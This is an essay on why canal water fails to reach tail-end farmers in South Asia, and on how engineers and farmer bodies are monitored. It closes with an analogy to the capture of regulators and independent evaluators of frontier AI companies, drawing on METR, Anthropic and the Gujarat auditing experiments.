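The two studies' findings on inequality conflict less than they seem to. Jacoby and colleagues found that transfer was worse where the large landowners were at the head. Das and Dutta measured how unequal landholdings were across the whole council, regardless of where the large farms were. They also looked at whether farm size was related to distance from the canal, but they grouped councils by the strength of that relationship and ignored its direction. They therefore put councils with the big farmers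 beside the canal in the same group as councils with the big farmers furthest from it, although the two should produce opposite results if landlords capture the councils. Das and Dutta could probably separate them with the data they already have.

The Punjab result on capture by upstream landowners is fairly convincing, and the Orissa result on complaints to council members is suggestive. The effects of measurement, scale, time and reserved seats are still guesses. For tail-end shortage on long channels, the Punjab study deserves more weight.

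### Reviews of many transfers

Other cases from the 50 countries ought to help settle the matter, and researchers have long been collecting them. Vermillion (1997) reviewed 29 studies in *Impacts of Irrigation Management Transfer*, published the year Andhra Pradesh passed its law, and was already proposing rules for more systematic research.

In *Irrigation reform in Asia*, Mukherji, Fuleki and colleagues (2010) scored 108 cases from 20 Asian countries on nine outcomes and impacts. They counted 42 as successes and found no overall improvement in the other 66. Most of the successes were in East Asia, especially China, where the government gave managers incentives to make the reform work. Farmers in successful schemes almost never grew rice, and successful schemes in South Asia often had help from a charity or similar group during the transfer. Orissa's councils, whose farmers all grew rice,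 don't fit that pattern.

The 39 per cent figure is not the chance that a transfer will succeed, because people choose which cases to write up, and a scheme could score well across nine measures without its tail getting more water. Only about 15 of the cases (about 14 per cent) compared the canal both with its own past and with a similar canal that had not been transferred. The Punjab and Orissa studies meet a higher standard than most of this literature.

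The review concluded that the idea of transfer was itself flawed, not just the way governments had carried it out. IWMI explains that communities often received responsibilities without the power or money to meet them, and remained much weaker than the department. This describes the Andhra Pradesh law quite well. But evidence too weak to show whether transfer worked can't show why it failed either, unless it describes the failures in unusual detail.

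Mukherji seems to have become more cautious. In *Re-visiting what we know about Irrigation Management Transfer*, Senanayake, Mukherji and Giordano (2015) reviewed 230 case studies of 181 transfers in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They rated almost all the studies' methods as weak or very weak, found that the studies did not represent transfers as a whole, and questioned whether anyone could draw an overall conclusion from them.

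A newer evaluation from Pakistan also gives mixed results. Arfan's *Exploring Water Governance Policy Framework for Enriching Participatory Irrigation Management Reforms* uses satellite data and surveys to compare one reformed and one unreformed canal in each of two provinces. Economic inequality between farmers was lower on the reformed canal in Sindh but higher on the one in Punjab. With only one pair in each province, any other difference between the canals could explain the result. Arfan's *Mapping Impact of Farmer's Organisation on the Equity of Water and Land* reports that a considerable gap between head and tail remained even on Sindh's reformed canal. Farmers at the head grew crops that need more water, so they could use more of it even when both ends cultivated a similar share of their land.

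Arfan's work is more useful on how the reform operated. The new provincial authorities never took control of the barrages, so they depended on the irrigation department for every release of water. In Sindh, the committees meant to allocate water met irregularly and kept no minutes, and former department officers still wrote the schedules. Irrigation staff did not cooperate with the farmer organisations. In the survey, 56 per cent of farmers said that large landholders dominated decisions in their associations.

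Another possible explanation for the Punjab results is that the department undermined the farmer organisations, and theft grew because nobody was really in charge. This and capture by landlords could both be true, since landlords would find a weak organisation easier to ignore. In 2019, Punjab restricted its farmer bodies to the watercourses below the outlets, which farmers had always been responsible for.

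### Should the tail run the organisation?

Jacoby and colleagues did not think their results justified abandoning transfer. They proposed giving tail-end farmers exclusive control of the farmer organisations, at least where power is very unequal.

Even without landlords or bribes, an honest election among farmers can leave the tail dry, because those who gain a little from taking extra water can outnumber those who lose their whole crop. In the earlier example of ten outlets, the first eight each take an extra quarter of a unit and leave none for the last two. At the yields used there, each of the eight gains one sack of grain and each of the last two loses ten, so the canal produces 88 sacks instead of 100. If each outlet has one vote, a vote to allow this would still pass eight to two.

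Farmers at the tail have the opposite interest. Water has to pass all the other outlets before it reaches them, so they benefit from stopping theft anywhere on the channel. They would also want silt removed from the head, while head-end farmers may prefer to leave it there.

Tail-end farmers given power over upstream outlets could abuse it too. If farmers at the last five outlets could shut the gates upstream and take two units of water each, the farms along the canal would produce 70 sacks in total, the same as when farmers at the first five take everything. This would be harder in Punjab, where outlets have no gates, but a tail-end committee could still have upstream outlets rebuilt too narrow. The rules would have to limit the committee to enforcing each outlet's legal share, and someone from outside the channel would have to enforce that limit.

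A more serious difficulty is that formal control may not be enough. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the failure in Punjab to landlords' informal power outweighing the farmers' new legal powers. The same landlords could put pressure on a committee of tail farmers, or farmers at the head could bribe it. Suppose the first five outlets each gain four sacks from theft, for a total of 20. Five committee members from the tail each farm a tenth of the land at their outlet, so each loses only one sack. The farmers at the head could give every member two sacks to ignore the theft and still keep ten. The members' neighbours would bear nearly all of the loss, as they do when an engineer takes the bribe.

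Where large landowners are at the tail, exclusive control would also give formal power to people who already have informal power, at the expense of small farmers upstream. Jacoby and Mansuri found that average holdings on untransferred channels were slightly larger at the tail, so this would not be rare. Head-end farmers without a vote might refuse to pay water taxes or help with repairs.

Even if every farmer obeys the rules, the last ones may still be worse off. In *From position to payoff*, Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) had 60 rice farmers in Bangladesh play a 30-round game in groups of five, taking turns to draw water from a shared supply. Players got about two units less water for each place later in the order. Quotas based on each player's crop stopped anyone from taking too much, but there was still sometimes too little left for the last players. The game was about groundwater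 and the players could not talk to each other, so it is only a rough guide to canals. But a tail-end committee that ended theft would face the same problem in a dry year, unless it could also change the order of turns or spread the shortage across the channel.

Nobody seems to have tried exclusive tail-end control and measured the result. Orissa's reserved seats come closest, but the upper reach ended up with about twice as many council members as the lower. A trial would be fairly simple in a province with as many channels as Punjab. The government could give randomly chosen channels a committee with a tail-end majority, leave the others under the usual rules, and compare gauge readings at both ends for a few years. It would also need to give the committees the right to inspect outlets during the January closure.

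A tail-end committee would still not control how much water entered its channel. Under a law like Andhra Pradesh's, it could prosecute a water thief only if an Executive Engineer agreed to make the complaint.

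## Can a government department serve the tail?

Even where farmers run the smaller canals, a public agency usually controls the dam and the main canal, so the tail still depends on how well that agency works. Wade compared the department he had studied in South India with the public bodies that ran canals in South Korea, and thought the Korean ones gave their staff much better reasons to deliver water. Some 30 years later, the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh reported a huge increase in canal irrigation without breaking up its irrigation department. Both cases suggest that a public agency can do much better than the one Wade studied in India. But neither includes flow readings from the head and tail of a canal, so the evidence that the tail gained is mostly indirect.

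### The patroller in India and Korea

On any gated canal, somebody has to walk or cycle along the banks, adjust the gates and report blockages. Managers rarely see this patroller at work and cannot easily tell afterwards what he did. Wade found that Andhra Pradesh and South Korea had almost opposite rules for the job.

| | Andhra Pradesh | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Own farm | No more than a marginal plot | Required, inside his area |
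| Who chooses him | The engineer in charge of the subdivision | Village headmen, with the canal body's approval |
| Length of appointment | Permanent after probation | One year, renewable by the headmen |
| Posting | Moves every six years | Stays in one place |
| Home village | Must be outside his area | Must be inside his area |

The Indian rules were meant to keep patrollers loyal to the department rather than to their neighbours, but the patrollers still felt closer to local people than to the engineers, who treated them as social inferiors. Korean patrollers had local ties too, but they suffered from water shortages like everyone else, and the headmen could replace any who served the area badly.

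This last incentive is weaker than it sounds. A Korean patroller looked after only 100 to 150 hectares, so he had no personal reason to care about farmers outside that area. If his own field was near the head of his area, he might not notice a shortage at its tail. Headmen could also choose a man who favoured the biggest landowners, which would be a serious risk in a place like Pakistan's Punjab.

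The two systems also supervised patrollers differently. In India, a foreman watched five or six patrollers and reported to a Supervisor, who reported to the next rank. In Korea, each of the other employees of the canal body, including the male clerks, was assigned one patroller to check on. Every few days they rode out unannounced on a light motorcycle to see whether he was working. The method was expensive because staff constantly crossed each other's paths, but they chatted to farmers on the way, so news from the fields reached every level of the office. An Assistant Engineer in Andhra Pradesh could invent a shortage because nobody else was likely to contradict him, whereas in Korea even a clerk who had ridden past the canal that morning might have done so.

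Korean staff were mostly local people who spent most of their careers in one organisation. They ate lunch together, held sports competitions and did callisthenics outside the headquarters on Friday mornings. Wade thought their sense of common purpose mattered as well as the formal incentives, but that such close ties could also make staff comfortable and corrupt. He thought outside inspection helped prevent this. A ministry team came at least once a year, sometimes for several days, and examined the canals as well as the accounts, whereas auditors in Andhra Pradesh checked only the accounts.

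South Korea's canals could supply farmers well without much fine adjustment, because land was usually scarcer than water and rice was the only crop. Wade did not claim that the Koreans were expert at running them. Few Korean systems covered more than 10,000 hectares, while a typical Indian canal served 50,000 to 100,000 or more. South Korea was also an authoritarian state under threat from the North, which probably made officials more disciplined. Wade had studied irrigation there for only three months, but in India for years. His comparison is good evidence that a state can design the patroller's job differently, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that doing so would get water to the tail of an Indian canal.

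### Why farmers might wait their turn

The Korean arrangements mattered to Wade because they helped farmers trust the staff. He thought many farmers would leave the gates alone if they believed that their water would come and that others would also hold back. A simple formula, which is a gloss on his argument, shows how much belief this takes. Suppose a crop is worth $V$ and fails without the next watering. A farmer can make sure of the water by taking it early, at a cost $c$ in lost sleep, quarrels and the risk of a fine. If he thinks the chance of getting water by waiting is $p$, he will wait when

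$$pV > V - c \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{V}$$

If a farmer's crop is worth Rs 1,000 and taking water early costs him Rs 100, he will wait only if he is more than 90 per cent sure of his turn. Suppose the chance is 95 per cent when the farmers upstream wait and 50 per cent when they do not. Either waiting or stealing can then sustain itself, because each farmer will do what he expects the others to do.

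Now suppose the department delivers the water only 60 per cent of the time, even when everyone upstream behaves. Nobody will wait, however much he trusts his neighbours. If the department improves this to 80 per cent, farmers will still take water early and the reform will look like a failure. Restraint becomes possible only above 90 per cent, and even then farmers have to notice the change and believe that others have too. This fits Wade's view that the department has to act first and keep its promises for a sustained period.

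Farmers judge officials by their competence and their intentions. On a large canal, where water can take a week to travel from head to tail, a farmer has little idea whether an engineer is competent, so his trust depends heavily on whether the engineer seems honest. Wade therefore wanted both to make officials more trustworthy and to change canals so that farmers would not need to trust them so much.

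### Four changes to the department

His first proposal was to separate canal operation from construction. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all had bodies whose main job was to run canals, while another organisation designed and built the large structures, so an engineer in a body that ran canals could not make his career by building a new dam.

Wade also wanted irrigators' fees to pay for operation. The Korean association he studied most closely covered about 80 per cent of its running costs from water charges. It charged by the irrigated hectare, which gives managers a reason to serve the tail. Suppose the farmers at each of the ten outlets in the earlier example pay Rs 100 in total if their land receives water. Equal sharing brings in Rs 1,000, but if farmers at the first five outlets take all the water, the income falls to Rs 500. A charge by volume would not give managers this reason, because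 the canal delivers ten units either way. An agency that sold water by volume might even prefer to supply the head, where less water leaks away before reaching a customer.

The third change was to narrow the organisation's territory to one canal system or watershed, so that staff would stay in the area and depend on its farmers. The last was to divide the canal at a point farmers could see. The small reservoirs described earlier would do this best, but besides the cost of land, they could lose a lot of water, fill with silt and create health hazards. In colonial Taiwan, Japanese engineers built them into the Taoyuan system but left them out of most other systems, partly because the land there was flatter.

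There were cheaper ways to make farmers less dependent on officials. In Gujarat, in western India, the department sold water in bulk to all the farmers on a small channel, who then divided it and collected the fees themselves. Wade found this promising, though the channel served only about 400 acres of sugar cane, a valuable crop that carries little risk. Canals in France and Morocco had automatic gates that left staff much less to decide, but the gates needed careful construction and a reliable supply at the head of the canal.

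Taiwan's experience suggests that the East Asian form can work on larger canals, since a few systems there covered more than 50,000 hectares. The form does not depend on farmers' votes either. The government appointed the head of each Taiwanese association and abolished its irrigators' council between 1975 and 1982. Wai Fung Lam, whose comparison of canals in Nepal appeared earlier, argued that Taiwan's associations worked because officials and farmers relied on each other's efforts. In 2020 Taiwan's government absorbed the associations into a national irrigation agency, which on paper brings Taiwan closer to the Indian form. Comparing deliveries to the tail before and after this change would be a good test of Wade's argument.

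### Madhya Pradesh waters the tail first

Madhya Pradesh made few of these changes. A single department, paid for by the state, continued to build and run canals across a state larger than Italy. In 2010 the chief minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, appointed a new irrigation secretary, Radheshyam Julaniya. He promised Julaniya a stable term, which protected him from the transfers that weakened Wade's engineers, and full support against local politicians who interfered with the canals. Shah, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Har Khet Ko Pani?*, visited canals and interviewed farmers and staff of every rank to find out what happened next. (The title means "water for every field".)

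The department revived an old rule that the tail gets water first. This was difficult at first because it challenged powerful farmers upstream. On some projects, staff avoided confrontation by asking tail-end farmers to prepare their land a week or so early, then sending the water down before farmers at the head were ready to use it.

Staff also stopped running every channel continuously at a low level and instead filled each distributary completely in turn, for a fixed period. A full channel carries water to its end, and a farmer can easily check whether water came on the promised day. The rotation was therefore an inexpensive way to introduce the kind of simple, visible rules that Wade wanted.

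Full channels burst if nobody maintains them. The department cleared the main canals before each season, while farmer organisations cleared the smaller ones. According to *Enhancing existing resources utilization through effective irrigation system management* (2021), a case study by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, annual spending rose from Rs 112 a hectare in 2009–10 to Rs 820 in 2015–16. Repairs to more than 4,000 small schemes doubled the land they served in two years, from 367,000 to 760,000 hectares.

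Julaniya held weekly video conferences with his engineers and asked whether the tail had water. The engineer-in-chief, the department's most senior engineer, also telephoned tail-end farmers at random from a list of about 4,000 numbers. A rough calculation shows why engineers might have worried about these calls. The department had 128 divisions, so the list would contain about 31 farmers from each. Suppose he rang 300 different farmers in a season (an invented figure), or 7.5 per cent of the list. If 15 of a division's 31 farmers had no water, the chance that he would reach at least one of them is

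$$1-(1-0.075)^{15} \approx 0.69$$

If only two were dry, the chance would be about 14 per cent. The calls could therefore expose an engineer who neglected most of the tail but would usually miss one who sold a single village's water.

### How much of the growth was real?

Shah and colleagues report that government canals irrigated less than 1 million hectares in 2010, 1.56 million in 2011 and 2.33 million in 2013. NITI Aayog reports that farmers' use of the available irrigation capacity rose from 32 to 85 per cent between 2009–10 and 2015–16. Its two references are the article by Shah and colleagues and one by Julaniya and others, so its figures are not independent confirmation.

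Part of the increase came because the department began to count land in the command area as canal-irrigated even if farmers pumped the water from wells or channels. Such a change can add hundreds of thousands of hectares to the total when the canals deliver no more water than before.

Wells were spreading at the same time. Between 2010 and 2013 the state issued 3.12 million temporary winter electricity connections, and power use for winter irrigation rose by 40 per cent. Satellite images show that winter cropping grew across the state between 2009 and 2014, most in western districts that rely on groundwater and less in the east and north-east, where much of the canal land is.

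New canals helped too. In slides published by Development Asia (2016), the department listed 1,236 schemes completed since 2010, nearly all small. NITI Aayog attributes 64 per cent of the growth to better management of existing schemes and the rest to new ones. The department says even a small project takes at least a year to build, so schemes started under Julaniya cannot explain much of the jump in 2011, though schemes begun earlier might.

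The best evidence that canal irrigation really grew comes from a national sample survey that the irrigation department did not run. The share of farmland irrigated by government canals rose nearly sixfold between the 2002–03 and 2012–13 rounds. A new counting rule inside the department should not have affected this figure, and neither should irrigation from wells, which the survey recorded separately. But the comparison covers a decade that includes the years before Julaniya arrived.

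Good rain may also have helped until 2013. Julaniya said that the irrigated area in canal commands rose even during the two droughts that followed, from 2.53 to 2.81 million hectares. These figures count land irrigated from any source, so they don't show how much of the increase came from canal water. Wells in the commands often kept working when wells elsewhere dried up. Some of their water had probably seeped from the canals, so the canals may have contributed indirectly to the increase.

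None of these figures separates the head of a canal from its tail. A canal can hardly double its irrigated area without reaching land further away, unless it gets more water or somebody changes the definition of irrigated area, and both happened to some extent in Madhya Pradesh. Tail-end farmers probably did gain, since senior officials asked about their supply and the staff had a practical method for improving it. I am much less confident in any estimate of how much they gained.

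India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), took a less favourable view of the department in its *Report of Comptroller and Auditor General of India on Economic Sector* (2017), which covers a World Bank project to modernise canals in six of the state's river basins. In 2012 the department dropped 362 irrigation schemes from the project and concentrated on the Chambal canals. About 94 per cent of the work it then undertook there was concrete lining, which was quick to finish and helped it meet its spending targets. It did not build the planned field channels, and it diverted Rs 2.06 billion meant for local distribution and canal automation. Lining can help the tail, but Wade would have expected a construction department to make these choices.

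Later audits also found shortfalls. On the state's Sindh river project, CAG found that farmers never used more than 64 per cent of the irrigation capacity between 2014 and 2019, partly because they grew different crops from the ones planned. Free Press Journal's *Madhya Pradesh* (2020) reports that 22 audited projects irrigated only 147,648 of the 314,090 hectares intended. These projects may not be typical, so they do not disprove the statewide figure of 85 per cent, but they make it harder to accept.

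Shah and colleagues warned that the gains would probably fade if Chouhan or Julaniya left, because the pressure to perform came from those two men and not from farmers. Irrigation fees brought in Rs 164.5 million in 2013–14, or about Rs 70 for each hectare the canals reportedly irrigated. That is less than a tenth of what the department was spending per hectare two years later, so farmers had little financial leverage over it. In June 2026 officials found illegal connections near Choli, which shows that at least one tail in the state was short of water again.

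### What went with lower corruption in city water agencies

Madhya Pradesh monitored its engineers closely, but their morale also improved. Shah and colleagues credited this mainly to the chief minister's support against local politicians, and partly to recognition for staff who did well. Davis (2004), in *Corruption in Public Service Delivery*, found a similar combination in agencies that supply drinking water and sanitation in India and Pakistan. Her team interviewed or held focus groups with more than 1,400 staff, customers and other informed people. Wherever corruption had fallen, staff had become answerable to new people, and changes in their working conditions had made them more ashamed to cheat.

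In Hyderabad, an application for a water connection used to pass through the local office and at least 14 other desks, and customers paid bribes along the way. The water board moved the whole process to one public counter. Staff could add to a customer's computer record but not alter it. They also had uniforms, training and an air-conditioned office. Several said that customers had offered them money, and one thought the job was not worth losing for a few rupees. Fifty recent customers reported a median bribe of less than a dollar, compared with 22 dollars for new connections across all the agencies Davis studied. The true fall in Hyderabad could be larger or smaller, because the 22 dollars is not a figure for Hyderabad before the change.

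In Ahmedabad, charities taught slum residents to weigh pipes and judge masonry, and one charity held the residents' contributions until the contractor had finished the work properly. Contractors said engineers no longer expected the usual kickback, because everyone knew the contractor could not recover it by cheating. The contractors in Wade's study, by contrast, could pay kickbacks of 8½ per cent or more because nobody independent measured what they built. The Ahmedabad engineers also met the residents every day and came to take pride in the work.

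Davis chose agencies that experts already considered successful, and most of the people her team interviewed were not chosen at random. The best projects also had new offices, special funding or unusual freedom from ordinary rules, any of which might explain their results. The lessons for canals are also limited because returning water to a farmer at the tail means taking it from someone upstream, while connecting a household to a water supply usually does its neighbours little harm. The farmer also cannot see who took his water, whereas a household knows whether its tap works.

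### Who sees the readings, and who can fake them?

Hyderabad also shows how staff can defeat monitoring they resent. The water board rated its managers by the share of complaints they resolved on time and displayed the ratings on screens in its offices. One manager in the old city thought the comparison unfair because, he said, his pipes were twice as old as those in a wealthy district. When the board checked 245 complaints recorded as resolved, about half the customers said nobody had made the repair. At that rate, a manager who scored 90 per cent would have fixed about 45 per cent of the problems.

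Shah (2012), in *Canal Irrigation Conundrum*, had argued for a similar comparison of canal managers' performance, like those used in businesses and schools, though he admitted it would be difficult. A fair comparison would have to allow for how much water each division received. Otherwise the engineer at the bottom of the main canal would be blamed for what happened upstream and would have good reason to invent his figures.

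In Madhya Pradesh, divisions entered their own figures into the department's monitoring system. CAG's *IT Audit on Implementation of "Enterprise Information Management System-EIMS"* examined the data up to the end of 2014, in the middle of the canal drive. Some entries for canal capacity were zero or 9,999,999,999 cubic metres a second. Of 26,486 records of dams, canals and other assets, 23,507 did not show how much land the asset irrigated each year. All 13 divisions the auditors visited used simple passwords. These are mostly signs of carelessness in the asset register and do not prove that anyone falsified the weekly irrigation figures, but a system that does not reject impossible values would also accept plausible false ones.

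The table compares the main ways of checking whether water arrives.

| Check | Who sees the result | How staff could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges at the head and tail (Punjab) | The department | Misreport the reading |
| Area figures entered by divisions (Madhya Pradesh) | Senior officials and the public | Enter false figures |
| Calls to tail-end farmers (Madhya Pradesh) | The engineer-in-chief | Choose which farmers go on the list, or put pressure on them |
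| Satellite images of crops | Whoever analyses them | Credit the canal with crops watered from wells |

The calls look hardest to defeat, because the information comes from people who lose if the engineer lies. NITI Aayog says that tail-end farmers also checked the department's published area figures. But farmers can only report a shortage, and someone with authority over the engineer has to act on it. If that person sold him his post, better information may change nothing.

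Satellite monitoring is difficult to corrupt, but it misses a lot. The images that Shah and colleagues used divided the land into squares of about six hectares, more than five times the size of the average farm in the Orissa survey. Even a sharper image would show only that a field was green, not whether its water came from the canal, a well or the rain. Satellites are therefore most useful where there are few wells, or for finding dry tails that officials have reported as irrigated.

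Recent announcements often leave out this kind of checking. In December 2025 Madhya Pradesh's water minister said the state had created about 1.69 million hectares of new irrigation capacity (Shukla, 2025, *MP brings over 16.8 lakh hectares land under irrigation*). Capacity is the area the canals could irrigate, and the state's problem in 2010 was that farmers were using only a third of it. In July 2026 a minister in Andhra Pradesh told engineers on the Vamsadhara project to make sure water reached the tail (Patnaik, 2026, *Officials to Ensure Irrigation Water Reaches Tail-End Farmers*). Such an order has little force unless the minister can find out from someone other than those engineers whether they obeyed it.

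Public readings help only if they are taken in the right places. In Tiruppur in November 2026, a reading showed farmers that their branch canal was carrying less water than officials had promised, but not where the rest had gone. Another gauge further upstream would have narrowed the search, as would a reading at each point where responsibility passes from one engineer to the next. At each of those points, the upstream engineer would want the reading to look high and the downstream engineer would want it to look low.

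Remote-controlled gates would make it harder for a farmer to bribe a gangman or move the gate himself at night. But an operator in a control room would still decide when to open them and could sell water too, perhaps sharing the money with fewer colleagues. To make selling water riskier, the department could copy the Hyderabad counter by keeping a log of every gate movement, which staff could add to but not change, and letting tail-end farmers read it.

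## What does this suggest about outside regulators of leading AI firms?

Governments have begun to oversee the companies that build the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. An official who decides whether a company may release such a model has something in common with one who operates a canal gate. Both make decisions that are worth a great deal to a few powerful parties, and the people who would suffer from a bad decision usually cannot see what the official did. Writers on AI policy do not seem to have made this comparison before. Because it is only an analogy, it can help identify what might go wrong with AI regulation, but it is not evidence that anything has.

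### Who is upstream?

| On the canal | In AI regulation |
|---|---|
| Head-end farmers | Companies that build frontier models |
| Tail-end farmers | People whom a model could harm |
| The official who controls the gates | The regulator |
| Politicians who can transfer the official | Politicians who can dismiss or overrule the regulator |
| Gauge readings | Test results, incident reports and company records |

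An AI company resembles a head-end farmer because it acts first. It can train a model and use it internally before anyone outside knows what the model can do. If it skips a safety test to release the model sooner, it gets the revenue while other people bear most of the risk. The comparison covers only this kind of risk, because many people also benefit from AI models, whereas tail-end farmers get nothing from a second unit of water used at the head.

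### Rules that outsiders cannot read

The engineers Wade studied could sell water partly because nobody else knew how much there was. American oversight of AI has a similar gap. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains the executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order, security agencies build a classified test of what a model can do in cyberattacks, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model falls under the scheme. Within weeks, the government had used the scheme to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

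The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers or who has access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called this system arbitrary and post hoc.

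The earlier formula for what a farmer would pay also applies to a company that does not know the rules. To use invented figures, suppose a delayed release would cost the company 300 million dollars, and it thinks good relations with officials would cut the chance of a delay from 30 to 10 per cent. Those relations are then worth up to 60 million dollars to it. The company could build them without bribery, by praising the administration in public or dropping its objections to some other policy. A clear published rule would make most of this goodwill worthless.

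None of these accounts alleges that an official sold an approval. There is better evidence that officials may use their discretion to settle other quarrels. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August, in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The following month, an appeals court upheld a parallel measure under a different law.

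The June episode is also poor evidence of capture by the industry as a whole, because a captured regulator would be unlikely to withdraw a leading company's best products. Strong users can also suffer from unpredictable officials. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc controls worse than anything his predecessor had proposed.

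Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability might help hackers. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish which models it had reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided.

### Who can overrule the regulator?

On the canals Wade studied, the market for posts gave politicians a hold over engineers that mattered more than the engineers' legal duties. The American task force that deals with AI companies also depends on politicians. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and the president can dismiss him at any time. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* says the administration prefers to regulate through broad executive discretion. An official who wanted to block a favoured company's model would need his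 superiors' support, and Congress has not passed a law that would help him if they refused.

That argument rests only on how the posts are set up. None of these accounts describes an official who lost his job for being strict with an AI company, so this lesson has the least evidence from AI.

Career pressure may also work differently for AI regulators. Wade's engineers stood to lose income if they were transferred, but an AI regulator could earn much more by leaving to work for a company he regulates. He might go easy on that company in the hope of a job, or come to see the world as its staff do, without any politician threatening him.

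Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts how the industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and seven thought the industry's prestige swayed officials. The experts worried most that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals. The study records what experts believe, much as Wade's interviews did, and does not measure how much any policy changed. The methods the experts described are mostly legal, so an anti-corruption bureau would have little to investigate.

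### How an honest evaluator can go easy on a company

The best evidence of influence without bribery comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and publishes risk assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it ran the project. METR offered companies a "silent exit", set itself a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim.

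A simple model shows why even a sincere evaluator might do this. Let $v$ be the public value of publishing a criticism, $\Delta$ the increase in the chance that the company ends the evaluator's access, and $A$ the public value of that future access. An evaluator who cares only about the public will publish when

$$v > \Delta \times A$$

If future access is worth 100 to the evaluator and publishing a criticism raises the risk of losing it by 5 percentage points, the evaluator will leave out any criticism worth less than 5 but still publish the most serious ones. The more good it expects to do with future access, the more it will leave out now, even if it has no dishonest motive.

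METR's record fits this fairly well, because it has published serious criticism. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

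This counts against the idea that Anthropic has captured METR, though readers cannot know how many smaller criticisms METR left out. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a real check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

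Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, stressed that Anthropic could not veto the findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* stressed that it could require some redactions. The new terms make it harder for Anthropic to suppress criticism, but the company still decides whether METR stays.

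### The Gujarat audits

Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. The state required the audits, and the auditors sent their reports to its pollution board. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there that writers on AI auditing often cite.

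The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not choose its auditor or withhold the fee. Independent teams repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

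Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59 per cent did. Even if every violation they reported was genuine, they missed nearly nine out of ten. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

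The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. It is still much stronger than most evidence on AI auditing. The table compares the two systems with current arrangements in AI.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Independent repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Not systematic |
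| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | Central fund | Random |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | None announced |
| Auditors promised by six companies | The company | Presumably the company | None announced |

In the December 2026 pledge described in the last row, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies' minimum standards for their own safety controls are not due until a month after they hire the auditors, so the auditors may start without a standard to check against.

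METR is in a better position than a Gujarat auditor. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Relying on donors solves most of the problem of being paid by the companies it evaluates, but each company still decides whether to give METR access.

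A second, independent evaluator with the same access could also rerun a random sample of the first one's AI tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Repeat tests would work best for questions with a definite answer, such as how often a model completes a dangerous task, and would help less when two honest evaluators could interpret the same evidence differently.

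A later experiment in Gujarat suggests that regulators should keep some discretion. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers doubled the inspection rate for some plants and chose the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the board's own inspectors were better at picking the worst polluters. The researchers estimated that an inspection the board chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. An AI regulator may likewise need freedom to choose which companies or models to examine closely, while random assignment is more useful for choosing the examiners.

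### What the public gets to see

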